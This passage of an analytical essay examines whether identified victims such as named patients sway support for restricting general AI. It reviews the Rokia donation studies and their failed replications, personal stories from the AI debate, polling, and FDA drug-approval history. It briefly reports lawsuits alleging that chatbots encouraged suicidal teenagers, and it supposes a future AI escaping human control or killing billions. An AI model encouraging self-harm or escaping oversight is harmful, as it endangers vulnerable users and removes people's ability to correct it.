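*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment. An experimenter paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five dollars each to complete an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, and said that any donation would go to her. The other described hunger in Africa in figures, such as three million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million people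 in Ethiopia who needed food immediately. People who received the letter about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who received the figures gave $1.17.

The difference is large, but the letters differ in almost every way. Rokia has a name, a face and a story, and she is one person. Her letter also tells donors that their gift will change her life for the better. The letter with figures on Ethiopia and Malawi makes no such promise, so a donor who cares only about results could reasonably prefer to help Rokia.

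Small and colleagues also tested whether people would correct themselves. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with the girl in the well as the example. The lesson made people more consistent but reduced the total given to hungry children, because gifts to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36 while gifts in response to the figures barely changed, from $1.17 to $1.26.

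Perhaps participants took the lesson as a hint that the researchers disapproved of giving so much to one child. The next study, with 99 people, tested this by telling some of them that people give less to statistical victims, rather than telling them that people give more to identified ones. The wording made no difference. A third study, with 159 people, dropped the lesson and showed some participants Rokia's photograph and the figures in the same letter. They gave her $1.43, against $2.38 from people who saw Rokia alone. In a fourth, with 165 people, some participants did arithmetic problems before they read the letter and others described their feelings about words such as "baby". People gave Rokia $1.19 after doing arithmetic and $2.34 after describing their feelings. Those who were shown the figures gave about $1.50 after either task.

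Small and colleagues think that Rokia's photograph produces sympathy and that calculation suppresses it, whereas statistics produce little sympathy to suppress. This explanation fits the donations, but the evidence on feelings is weaker. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. Feelings predicted gifts somewhat better among those who read about Rokia, but with about thirty people in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

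Seeing two appeals at once seems to have an effect similar to the lesson's. Small and colleagues describe another 2005 study, in which Kogut and Ritov let some people give to a single identified child, an identified group, or both. Among people who saw only one appeal, those shown the single child gave more than those shown the group. People who saw both gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them gave anything and the average gift was smaller.

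If these results carried over to AI, answering a moving story about a patient by pointing out how such stories work would make people care less about the patient and no more about anyone else. Small and colleagues say only that donors' gifts were inconsistent and that there is no correct amount to give. They do not claim that donors gave Rokia too much. They even suggest that charities may do more good by using one child's face to raise money for many than by describing the whole problem accurately.

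### The larger studies

Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was r = .05. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw an identified victim would be more helpful than a randomly chosen person who saw a statistical victim about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

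Even that estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and small experiments find large effects by luck more often than big ones do. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalyzed the same 41 results and found moderate evidence of this kind of bias. Feldman gives the figures in a signed peer review. The corrected average was r = .002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The three largest studies had all found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

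Photographs may still work in some cases even though the average effect is near zero. Lee and Feeley found the effect to be reliable mainly for single victims and for certain appeals, such as a request for money with a photograph of a child who is not to blame for being poor. Rokia's case roughly fits that description, but the case of a sixty-year-old man with pancreatic cancer, used in an argument about computing limits, is very different.

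But Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment, and identifying the victim explained between 0 and 0.3 percent of the variation in donations, compared with about 6 percent in the original. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, in a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

Majumder and colleagues repeated the study of the sick children. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. Participants read about one child or eight and said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give. The average was about three dollars. Neither the number of children nor whether they had names and photographs made a significant difference to the amount. The original study had 112 participants, and this one was large enough to detect a much smaller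 effect.

Identifying the children by nationality did affect how much people offered. Participants who learned that the children were Russian offered less than those who knew nothing about the children, so identifying victims can reduce the help they receive.

Feldman worked on both replications and on the one by Ziano and colleagues. Feldman's review discloses this as a possible conflict of interest, and Feldman writes there of starting out "hoping to find a solid phenomenon". So it matters that other groups have had similar results. According to Feldman, Hajdi Moche and Daniel Västfjäll ran three studies with 1,508 people from different countries in 2021 and found no overall effect of identifying the victim. Västfjäll was not already a skeptic, having earlier published evidence that compassion fades as the number of victims grows. In 2024, Linh Vu and colleagues found no effect on altruism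 in two experiments with 3,671 people.

The evidence that people prefer helping one victim over several is not much stronger. In a 2023 study on Feldman's list, three adults got more help than one. In another, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one. A third paper found that adding a photograph increased donations, but its results did not fit a preference for a single victim.

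Doubts about the effect have spread slowly. In an interview with the podcast Social Science Bites (2023), Deborah Small, who led the Rokia study, still said that a face brings in more donations than a statistic. The doubts also extend beyond this effect. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a project at VU Amsterdam to find out which of thousands of published findings about giving hold up when tested again.

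### Were the replications fair?

People may feel differently about an imaginary gift than they would with real money in their hands. Small and Loewenstein made this point in 2003 about a follow-up survey of students who were not giving anything away. The survey found no more sympathy for a family the charity had chosen than for one it had not. The objection applies to some extent to Maier and colleagues, who asked about hypothetical donations, whereas people in the original Rokia study had five real dollar bills. It applies much less to Majumder and colleagues, because the study they repeated had also used imaginary money.

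Some evidence points the other way. In a 2022 study that Feldman summarizes, Swedish participants said they would give more to a single victim than to a group, but their actual donations did not show this preference. If a sad photograph makes people want to look generous, it might raise what they promise more than what they give. Some newer research avoids this problem by measuring real donations. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), which is about whether charts numb their readers to suffering, let participants donate part of their own pay.

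Majumder and colleagues raise a different problem with their own study. Israeli students could name any sum, but the Americans could offer at most five dollars, and in one condition 36 percent of them offered the full amount. Those people could not show that they would have given more to an identified child. Still, most participants could have offered more, and the same scale did detect the lower offers to Russian children.

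Online workers may also differ from students. They fill in many surveys, so they may read quickly or have already seen an appeal like Rokia's. But other well-known effects have replicated on Mechanical Turk, including people's tendency to think themselves better than average. And if the effect appears only among students, or only with one set of photographs, we can't learn much from it about how people in a country argue over a law.

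The finding that people give more to a family a charity has already chosen than to one it is about to choose has not failed to replicate, because neither Maier and colleagues nor Majumder and colleagues tested it. Both groups varied names, photographs and numbers of victims. Feldman's list of studies includes a failed replication of "Small et al. (2003)", but this is a mistake, and the entry refers to the Rokia experiment. The finding comes from 310 people in all and badly needs a large test of its own.

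The evidence makes a large, general identified-victim effect very unlikely. A photograph probably does raise more money for some charities, and people may give a little more to a recipient who has already been chosen than to one who hasn't.

### From five dollars to a law

Nearly all these experiments measure small gifts. The usual sum is five dollars, which the experimenter has just given the donor, and the decision takes a few minutes. The gift leaves nobody but the donor worse off. A voter who opposes a restriction on general AI for the sake of patients gives up nothing immediately but may help expose other people to danger, while a voter who supports one may deny patients a cure.

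Voters and legislators also hear from both sides. Someone who sees only an advertisement with a patient in it is much like someone who reads only about Rokia. But a senator at a hearing hears from the patients and hears the warnings too, and the experiments in which people saw two appeals at once suggest that this weakens the effect of the single case, though it might also make the senator care less about everyone.

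A few studies come closer to public decisions. When people considered closing a freeway for a trapped driver, the victim's photograph and family made no consistent difference to them. Feldman also lists 2021 work by Nick Byrd and Michał Białek, who looked at whether identified victims made people more willing to follow public health advice and found no strong support for the idea. *A Life, Not a Nameless Victim* (2026) is about whether jurors judge a defendant's guilt differently after seeing photographs of the murder victim when alive.

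None of these people were weighing a law whose benefits and dangers were both uncertain. We can't conclude from donations that a patient's story has no influence on opinions about AI, but they give us no reason to expect a large influence. Campaigners may use such stories anyway. Jenni and Loewenstein warned in 1997 that if policy gives identified victims more weight, advocates have an incentive to emphasize the particular people their policy would save, and to point out that nobody knows whom the other policy would save.

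## Which named people appear in the dispute over AI, and do they change minds?

People on both sides of the AI dispute talk about individuals, but mostly about their own dead parents, patients whom existing AI has helped, and teenagers whose families blame a chatbot for their deaths. A restriction passed now could neither cause nor prevent the deaths of most of these people.

### Patients in the case for speed

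Executives of AI companies seldom name a patient when they talk about curing disease. In clips that the Center for Humane Technology played on its podcast, Amodei says AI will "help us cure cancer", Sam Altman of OpenAI hopes for tools that "one day" can help with it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks that "maybe we can cure all disease". The host, Tristan Harris, says that people who want to speed up AI speak of an "invisible graveyard" of patients whom faster progress would have saved. The phrase describes statistical victims, because nobody can say who those patients are.

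OpenAI has also made the case with statistics. It points out that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century before it was eradicated, that clinical trials now take nearly seven and a half years on average, and that cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide.

OpenAI presented a patient when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman spoke with Carolina Millon, the wife of an OpenAI employee, who had used ChatGPT to understand her cancer diagnosis and think through her treatment. Her story suggests that a chatbot can help a patient understand her choices. But it has little bearing on whether to restrict AI, because a law against building more powerful systems need not take away the one she used.

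The most affecting story on this side is Amodei's own. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he recalls that his father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Within four years, a breakthrough turned the illness from 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable. Amodei was studying theoretical physics at Princeton when his father died, and he switched to biology. He later came to think AI was the only technology that could cope with biology's complexity.

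Suppose 100 people have this illness, and 50 die with the old treatment but only 5 with the new one. If those 5 would have died either way, the new treatment would have saved the other 45. Someone who died under the old treatment therefore had a 90 percent chance (45 out of 50) of being one of those 45. This makes Riccardo Amodei very nearly an identified victim of slow research. Today's patients are all much further from being identified victims of a restriction. But we can say this about him only because the new treatment now exists. Before he died, nobody could have known that a cure was four years away.

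Amodei brought up his father's death to show that he knew the harm delay can do, not to argue against all rules for AI. When Big Technology interviewed him, he was calling for controls on exports of AI chips and opposing a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and critics were calling him a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down. Fortune (2025) likewise reports that the death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems". He was answering a charge about his motives, and the story doesn't show whether the cures would come or how much danger is worth accepting for them.

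### People with cancer in the family who want restraint

Harris, who opposes the race to superintelligence, lost his mother to cancer in 2018. His co-host, Aza Raskin, lost his father to pancreatic cancer. Javorsky's father died of cancer more than a decade ago, and when she reviewed the medical literature for her essay on AI, she found that the survival rate had hardly changed since.

In Amodei's story, four years of research turned a disease that killed half its patients into one that kills few, while in Javorsky's, more than ten years of research made almost no difference. Each story is about one disease, and we would need to know which kind is more common to estimate how many people a delay would hurt. Families that lose someone shortly before a cure have an especially painful story to tell, so we probably hear about such cases disproportionately often.

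Losing a parent to cancer evidently doesn't determine what someone thinks about AI. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so any large debate will include people on each side who have lost someone to it.

Harris believes that family illness influences legislators. He recalls hearing, before a Senate forum on AI, about a senator who was drawn to the hope of a cure because of cancer in the family. He thinks it was Mike Rounds of South Dakota. This is an uncertain memory about one person, and even if it is accurate, a relative's illness is very different from a stranger's photograph in an advertisement.

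Emma Pierson, an AI professor, might need a cure that a restriction would delay, but she hopes for delays anyway. She explains why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that gave her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around then she met Amodei, who was working on early cancer detection at Stanford and became her mentor. She wrote the essay at 35, a few weeks after surgeons had removed her ovaries. One in four carriers of her mutation get breast cancer by 40, and her mother had it at 45. She writes that this would be "a fabulous time" in her life for a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, but admits to hoping that OpenAI's next major model would be a disappointment.

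Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect a cure soon. Like Javorsky, she thinks scarce data and slow trials are slowing progress. She cites a survey she advised, in which most AI experts expected slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they have. Her doctoral students now describe their ideas in plain English and leave the programming to AI, and one had just made a medical discovery with its help.

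Her other reason is that general AI would do much more than medicine. If curing cancer were its only effect, she writes, she would cheer for it. As an example of how badly prepared we are, she cites the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model that month. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions. According to Pierson, this made it far less useful for cancer research than weaker earlier models. Anthropic called the measure temporary, but it is a real case in which a precaution against mass death hindered medicine, and if it left any patients worse off, we will never know who they are.

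Pierson describes a smaller sacrifice than her essay's title suggests. She thinks AI is unlikely to cure cancer in the next few years, so she expects to lose little by waiting. A woman with the same mutation who believed Amodei's timetable would be giving up much more, as would a patient with a year to live, and Pierson can accept the risk only for herself.

She shows that opponents of a restriction cannot claim to speak for everyone at risk of cancer. We know her name and a good deal about her body, but she isn't an identified victim. Three in four carriers reach 40 without breast cancer, and nobody knows whether she will ever need a drug that a restriction has delayed.

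### Teenagers who died after using chatbots

AI may already have its own identified victims. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle with her and several other families. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI four months later, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

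Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The next month, California enacted a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had supported. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Later in October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the GUARD Act, to ban AI companions for minors.

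The parents' stories probably helped the California bill become law, but a state senator had introduced it in January 2025, before Adam Raine died. The law requires reminders and safety procedures, which restrict companies much less than a pause would. Protecting children is also popular. When Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025, privacy and child safety were the only two of eight areas in which a majority wanted the government to have more than a minimal role in AI. The lawsuits had been in the news for months by then, so we can't tell whether the stories created this support or whether it already existed.

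If their families are right about the cause, these teenagers are identified victims of AI, but not of the catastrophe that a restriction on general AI is meant to prevent. They died one at a time after using products already on the market, and a chatbot doesn't need superhuman ability to say something harmful to a child in distress. California's law would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control, and Congress could pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act without making companion chatbots any safer, since a system too small for the pause to cover can hold the same conversations.

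These deaths are still some evidence about the larger danger. A company that can't keep its chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager may also fail to control a far more capable system, but a harmful conversation is a long way from an AI that can kill billions of people and does so. Carolina Millon's story is likewise limited evidence about the larger benefits. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis well gives us only a little reason to expect that a later system could cure the disease.

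### What the polls ask

Americans are hopeful about AI in medicine. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 57 percent of 1,330 people expected AI to have a positive effect on "medical research and discoveries" over the next ten years, and 16 percent expected a negative one. For the economy, the figures were 19 percent positive and 38 percent negative. When Anthropic asked people to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48 percent included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, well ahead of any other hope. People seem less sure about AI's effect on their own care. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Americans as divided on what AI will do to health care.

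In AP-NORC's September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 27 percent thought the speed was "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation.

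Most people want cures from AI, and most also want it to develop more slowly. These views are consistent if they think, as Javorsky does, that cures don't depend on the race to superintelligence. They may also never have considered that they might have to give up one to get the other, and someone who answers "too fast" doesn't have to say what they would give up.

Some pollsters ask people to weigh AI rules against something else, usually the speed of development or a lead over China. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Nine percent chose speed and 11 percent were unsure, which leaves about 80 percent for the rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered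 voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. We can't tell from either result what people would say if stricter rules delayed a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, which many of them would care about much more than a lead over China.

Two statements in a survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025 come closer. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, asked how far people agreed with them:

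| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

People rejected the second statement by almost two to one, so most of those with an opinion didn't think AI should be ruled out regardless of its benefits. They split about evenly on whether the benefits make it a duty to build AI. But neither statement specifies the benefits. Both also concern AI in general, and the description people read beforehand gave self-driving cars and music recommendations as examples. Someone could think it irresponsible not to create AI of that kind and still want to ban superintelligence.

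By early 2026, voters who were asked to weigh everything at once were more negative. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 57 percent thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34 percent thought the opposite. Each voter decided which costs and benefits to count, so one who was thinking of job losses and homework would have told us nothing about their views on cancer or extinction.

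Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters about making it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than any that exists, until further research had proved such systems safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that when the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21 percent chose the ban and 66 percent chose the measures.

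The wording of the ban was nearly identical both times, so changing the alternative alone moved support for the ban by 42 points. A patient's story would have to be extraordinarily powerful to have as large an effect. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the full wording, and neither version mentioned that a ban might delay a cure. Mentioning this, even without a patient's story, might lower support considerably.

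### How bad do people think extinction is?

Voters may also give little weight to catastrophe victims for reasons unrelated to whether the victims can be identified. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

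This leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5 to 6 percent of all other voters. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made very little difference to whether people named it as a top issue. Perhaps they thought extinction was far in the future, or saw nothing a government could do about it. Some may have said "likely" without believing it.

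Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested in 2019 whether people see extinction as much worse than a disaster with survivors. Their paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, builds on a thought experiment by Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no disaster, a disaster that immediately kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked which step was worse, from no disaster to 80 percent dead or from 80 percent dead to extinction. Someone who chooses the second step thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because they judge the loss of the last 20 percent of people to be worse than the loss of the first 80 percent.

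In the main version, fewer than one in four British participants chose the second step. A little under half chose it when the victims were zebras, or when the disaster made people infertile instead of killing them. About half chose it when first reminded that survivors could rebuild and that extinction would end humanity's whole future. About three quarters chose it when they read that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future.

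Schubert and colleagues concluded that people mostly think about the deaths and suffering a disaster directly causes, and don't consider the long-term future unless something prompts them to. If so, a supporter of a restriction will usually be more persuasive by appealing to concern for people alive now than for generations who may never be born. It also means that most participants were close to the equivalence view described earlier without knowing it. But many changed their answers when reminded of the long-term future, so they didn't hold that view firmly.

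In a later series of studies, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues examined how high a priority people think preventing extinction should be. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. People wanted society to spend much more on preventing it, but thought the chance would have to be about 30 percent before prevention became the top priority. Presenting them with arguments did little to change their views.

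By that standard, most of the voters in Jain's poll who called extinction from AI likely should put it first, since "likely" ordinarily means more than 30 percent, but almost none did. This makes the 27 percent hard to interpret and is a reason to ask people whether they support a particular law, not only how worried they are.

### An experiment on patients and a pause

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the way patients are described changes support for a restriction on AI, though a direct test would not be difficult.

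Every participant would read about the same law, for example a five-year pause on training AI above a fixed level of computing power. They would also see the same estimates of how likely the pause is to delay a cure and to prevent a catastrophe, and of how many people would die in each case. Half would also read about one patient, with a name, age and photograph, while the other half would see only the number of patients. Independently, half would read about one person who would die in the catastrophe, described in the same detail, and the rest would see only a number, which makes four versions in all. Participants would then say whether they would vote for the law.

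Because everyone hears about both groups, the test is more like a Senate hearing than a charity's letter. It could also show whether the two stories cancel out or one has a larger effect. If the patient's story cut support for the pause by four points and the catastrophe victim's story raised it by four, advocates for patients would have an advantage only while the other side used statistics instead of a story.

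The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even an effect as large as Lee and Feeley's average (r = .05). A sample the size of the original Rokia study would be far too small. Testing whether one story changes the effect of the other could take four times as many people.

Researchers would also have to describe the patient honestly. They could write that Maria has leukemia and might die because of the pause, but not that she will, since nobody knows that about any patient. A separate version stating that she will die because of the pause would still be worth testing, because comparing the two would show how much of the effect depends on a claim that no advocate can truthfully make.

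The catastrophe victim's story is harder to write than the patient's because readers can't picture a man dying in an AI catastrophe without picturing the catastrophe, and a detailed scenario may make the event seem more likely, whoever is in it. The researchers should therefore ask all participants, after they vote, how likely they think the cure and the catastrophe are. If a story changes votes only among people whose estimates it also changes, they may be treating it as evidence, though it is poor evidence, rather than responding out of sympathy for the victim.

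## What happened when earlier rules set patients against unseen victims?

No experiment has tested whether a patient's story turns people against a restriction on AI, but lawmakers, courts and health services have been choosing between patients and unseen victims for more than sixty years. Visible patients defeated restrictions in only some of those cases. The best-known restriction in medicine, the 1962 American law on new drugs, passed after the public had seen children harmed by a drug, but hardly anyone saw the patients who then waited longer for good drugs.

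Famous cases are a biased sample, since historians tend to forget patients who campaigned and failed. These rules also did not guard against a risk to everyone at once. An unsafe drug harms the people exposed to it, and a regulator can withdraw it once the harm is known. We can therefore learn something from this history about how visible victims affect politics, but much less about how cautious to be with general AI.

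### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took for morning sickness. Thousands of their children were born with shortened, missing or flipper-like arms and legs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug because the company seeking approval had too little evidence that it was safe. The company had already sent it to 1,200 American doctors, and according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, 17 American babies were born with deformities tied to the drug.

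Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices and misleading advertisements. After the news about thalidomide, he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Until then, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. The new law required companies to wait for approval and to show in well-controlled studies that their drugs worked.

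Congress could protect only future patients, whom nobody could name. The children were visible, but they were not identified victims of the choice Congress was making, because no law could undo their injuries. Their injuries made the statistical danger to future patients easy to picture.

The law was also an odd response to the disaster. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old rules, and the main new requirement was proof that a drug works, whereas the problem with thalidomide was safety. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, writing in Regulation (2024), a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, cite two drug researchers who think the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the American market. Even if the researchers are right, the law may have prevented other disasters. But Congress seems to have responded more to the victims than to the failure that harmed them.

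### The patients who waited

Companies introduced far fewer drugs after 1962. According to a Cato Institute article, the average fell from 50 innovative drugs a year in 1955–60 to 17 in 1965–70. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this slowdown cost consumers much more than the law saved them. In a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson call the law a second and worse tragedy that has led to "six decades of lost lives".

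The fall from 50 to 17 overstates the loss. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries, so the law cannot explain the whole decline. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless, so patients lost nothing by not getting them. The 1962 law required the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, and by 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

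Drugs that were already on sale abroad are better evidence. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 14 important drugs in *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) and found that 13 had been available in another country first. The United States got propranolol, a major advance against high blood pressure, more than seven years after Britain, and the epilepsy drug sodium valproate about six years after Switzerland. The FDA was supposed to decide on an application within six months unless the company agreed to wait. Applications filed in 1975 and approved by May 1979 took an average of 20 months, and only one took less than six.

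The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated, according to Econlib, that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sedatives because the FDA was five years behind Britain in clearing a safer one, nitrazepam. Nobody can say which of the people who died would have switched to nitrazepam and lived.

These estimates are still much firmer than any estimate of the harm a restriction on AI would cause. Wardell knew that nitrazepam existed and how people in Britain had fared on it. To count the victims of a delayed AI cure, we would have to guess whether the cure would have existed at all, which is closer to Peltzman's problem than to Wardell's. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) gives a better example of the benefits of speed, the fast approval of COVID vaccines in 2020, but those vaccines also existed and had been through large trials. Mulligan adds that people who are waiting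 for a drug often take something else that may be neither safe nor effective.

FDA officials had good reason to be slow. They told the GAO that congressional hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s, some of which criticized the agency's handling of drugs still under review, had made it very cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to the victims' families, while few people will know if an official delays a good one. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, list this among the political reasons why governments protect identified people, because it is easier to blame a decision-maker for a death that can be traced to the decision.

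It isn't clear that an AI regulator would have the same incentive. A chatbot that harms a child can lead to hearings, and so could an accident that kills thousands. But after an extinction there would be nobody left to hold a hearing. Congress also couldn't wait for victims before it acted, the way it did with thalidomide.

### AIDS patients and faster approval

In the 1970s, consumers began to win fights against the FDA. After studies found that saccharin, the only artificial sweetener on the market, caused cancer in rats, the agency proposed in 1977 to ban it, as the law required. Grossman (2015), in *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient in Twenty-First Century*, reports that Americans opposed the ban by 76 percent to 15, and Congress suspended it that year. Nobody could identify the people who might get cancer from saccharin. The ban's opponents did not need a touching story about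 a particular diabetic, because millions of people drank diet soda and did not want to give it up.

The same year, supporters packed FDA hearings on laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from apricot pits. Half the states legalized it. A trial sponsored by the National Cancer Institute confirmed a few years later that laetrile did not work, so in this case sick people and their allies had defeated a restriction that protected them.

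AIDS activists had a much better case, because their disease was killing almost everyone who had it and companies were already testing drugs. Under pressure from them, the FDA let patients take AZT outside trials in 1986 and approved it the next year, less than two years after its maker applied to begin testing it in people. The activists still thought the agency was too slow. In 1988, the group ACT UP staged a symbolic takeover of the FDA's headquarters, with a handbook that said "people with HIV are consumers too". The FDA soon issued rules for faster approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases.

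It also adopted a "parallel track", which gave an unapproved drug to patients who did not qualify for the trial. In 1991 it approved another AIDS drug, ddI, based on surrogate endpoints. These are measurements, such as a blood count, that are reasonably likely to predict whether patients will do better. The next year it wrote this approach into its rules for all serious illnesses. Relying on such measurements saves years compared with waiting to see who dies, but it can also let through a drug that improves the measurement without helping the patient.

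The activists deserve much of the credit, but they had powerful allies in the drug companies. *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA* (Olson, 2002) says the companies were also complaining about delays, at a time when an average review took about two and a half years. The result was a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes the view that people with HIV made the agency see it was "protecting people to death". The effect of seeing the patients would be hard to separate from the effects of their organization, their expertise and the industry's money.

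Patients also disagreed with each other. In a 2017 article in Proto, the activist Gregg Gonsalves recalls a dispute over whether to allow more time for testing protease inhibitors, a new class of AIDS drugs. Those who wanted speed won, and the FDA approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 97 days. "We got lucky," Gonsalves says, because the drug changed the course of the epidemic although its safety was still an open question. Drug companies then learned to enlist patient groups, and sometimes to create them.

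Later campaigns turned out less well. MDedge's *Do Neurology Patient Advocacy Groups Wield Too Much Power* describes a 2016 meeting at which 52 speakers, most of them from patient groups, pleaded for eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in boys. The FDA's advisers voted against the drug, but the agency approved it. In 2022, the advisers voted against Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, and then for it at a second meeting. The FDA approved it, and the maker withdrew it in 2024 after it did no better than a placebo in a larger trial.

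Visible patients can get a restriction loosened. But AZT already existed, and people with AIDS who took it early were mostly risking their own lives. Giving patients general AI sooner would expose everyone else to whatever risk it carries.

### A right to unapproved drugs

Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of head and neck cancer in 2001. She had tried and failed to get cetuximab, an experimental drug her doctor thought might help. The FDA approved it for her kind of cancer in 2006. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the agency in 2003, arguing that terminally ill patients with no other options have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed the first phase of human testing. That phase mainly tests safety, usually in 20 to 80 people.

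The Abigail Alliance accepted long testing for patients who have alternatives, but said that for the dying, the remaining steps may mean "a delay that is fatal". Two of three appeal judges agreed in 2006. The full D.C. Circuit reversed them by 8 votes to 2 in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The majority held that a dying patient's right to drugs still being tested is not "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". SCOTUSblog reported that the dissenters thought the case was about "a right to save one's life". The Supreme Court declined to hear it.

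The government's argument relied on the harm to patients who were not in court. Only 5 percent of cancer drugs that begin human testing win approval, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2007), so most patients who got the access the Alliance wanted would have gained nothing and some would have died sooner. Open access could also ruin the trials. If anyone can buy a new drug, few patients will join a trial that gives it to only half the volunteers, and a company that can already sell the drug has less reason to finish the trial. Future patients would then not know which drugs work.

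A group of visible, dying patients lost to statistical ones. The ruling is weak evidence about sympathy, because the judges were deciding what the Constitution protects, not whose lives mattered more. The same cause did very well with legislators, which suggests that it matters who makes the decision.

Forty-one states passed laws on a "right to try" unapproved drugs, and Congress followed in 2018. The full name of the federal act includes the names of four patients, one of whom had already died. If people with life-threatening illnesses have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial, the act lets them take a drug without asking the FDA, as long as the drug has completed the first phase of testing.

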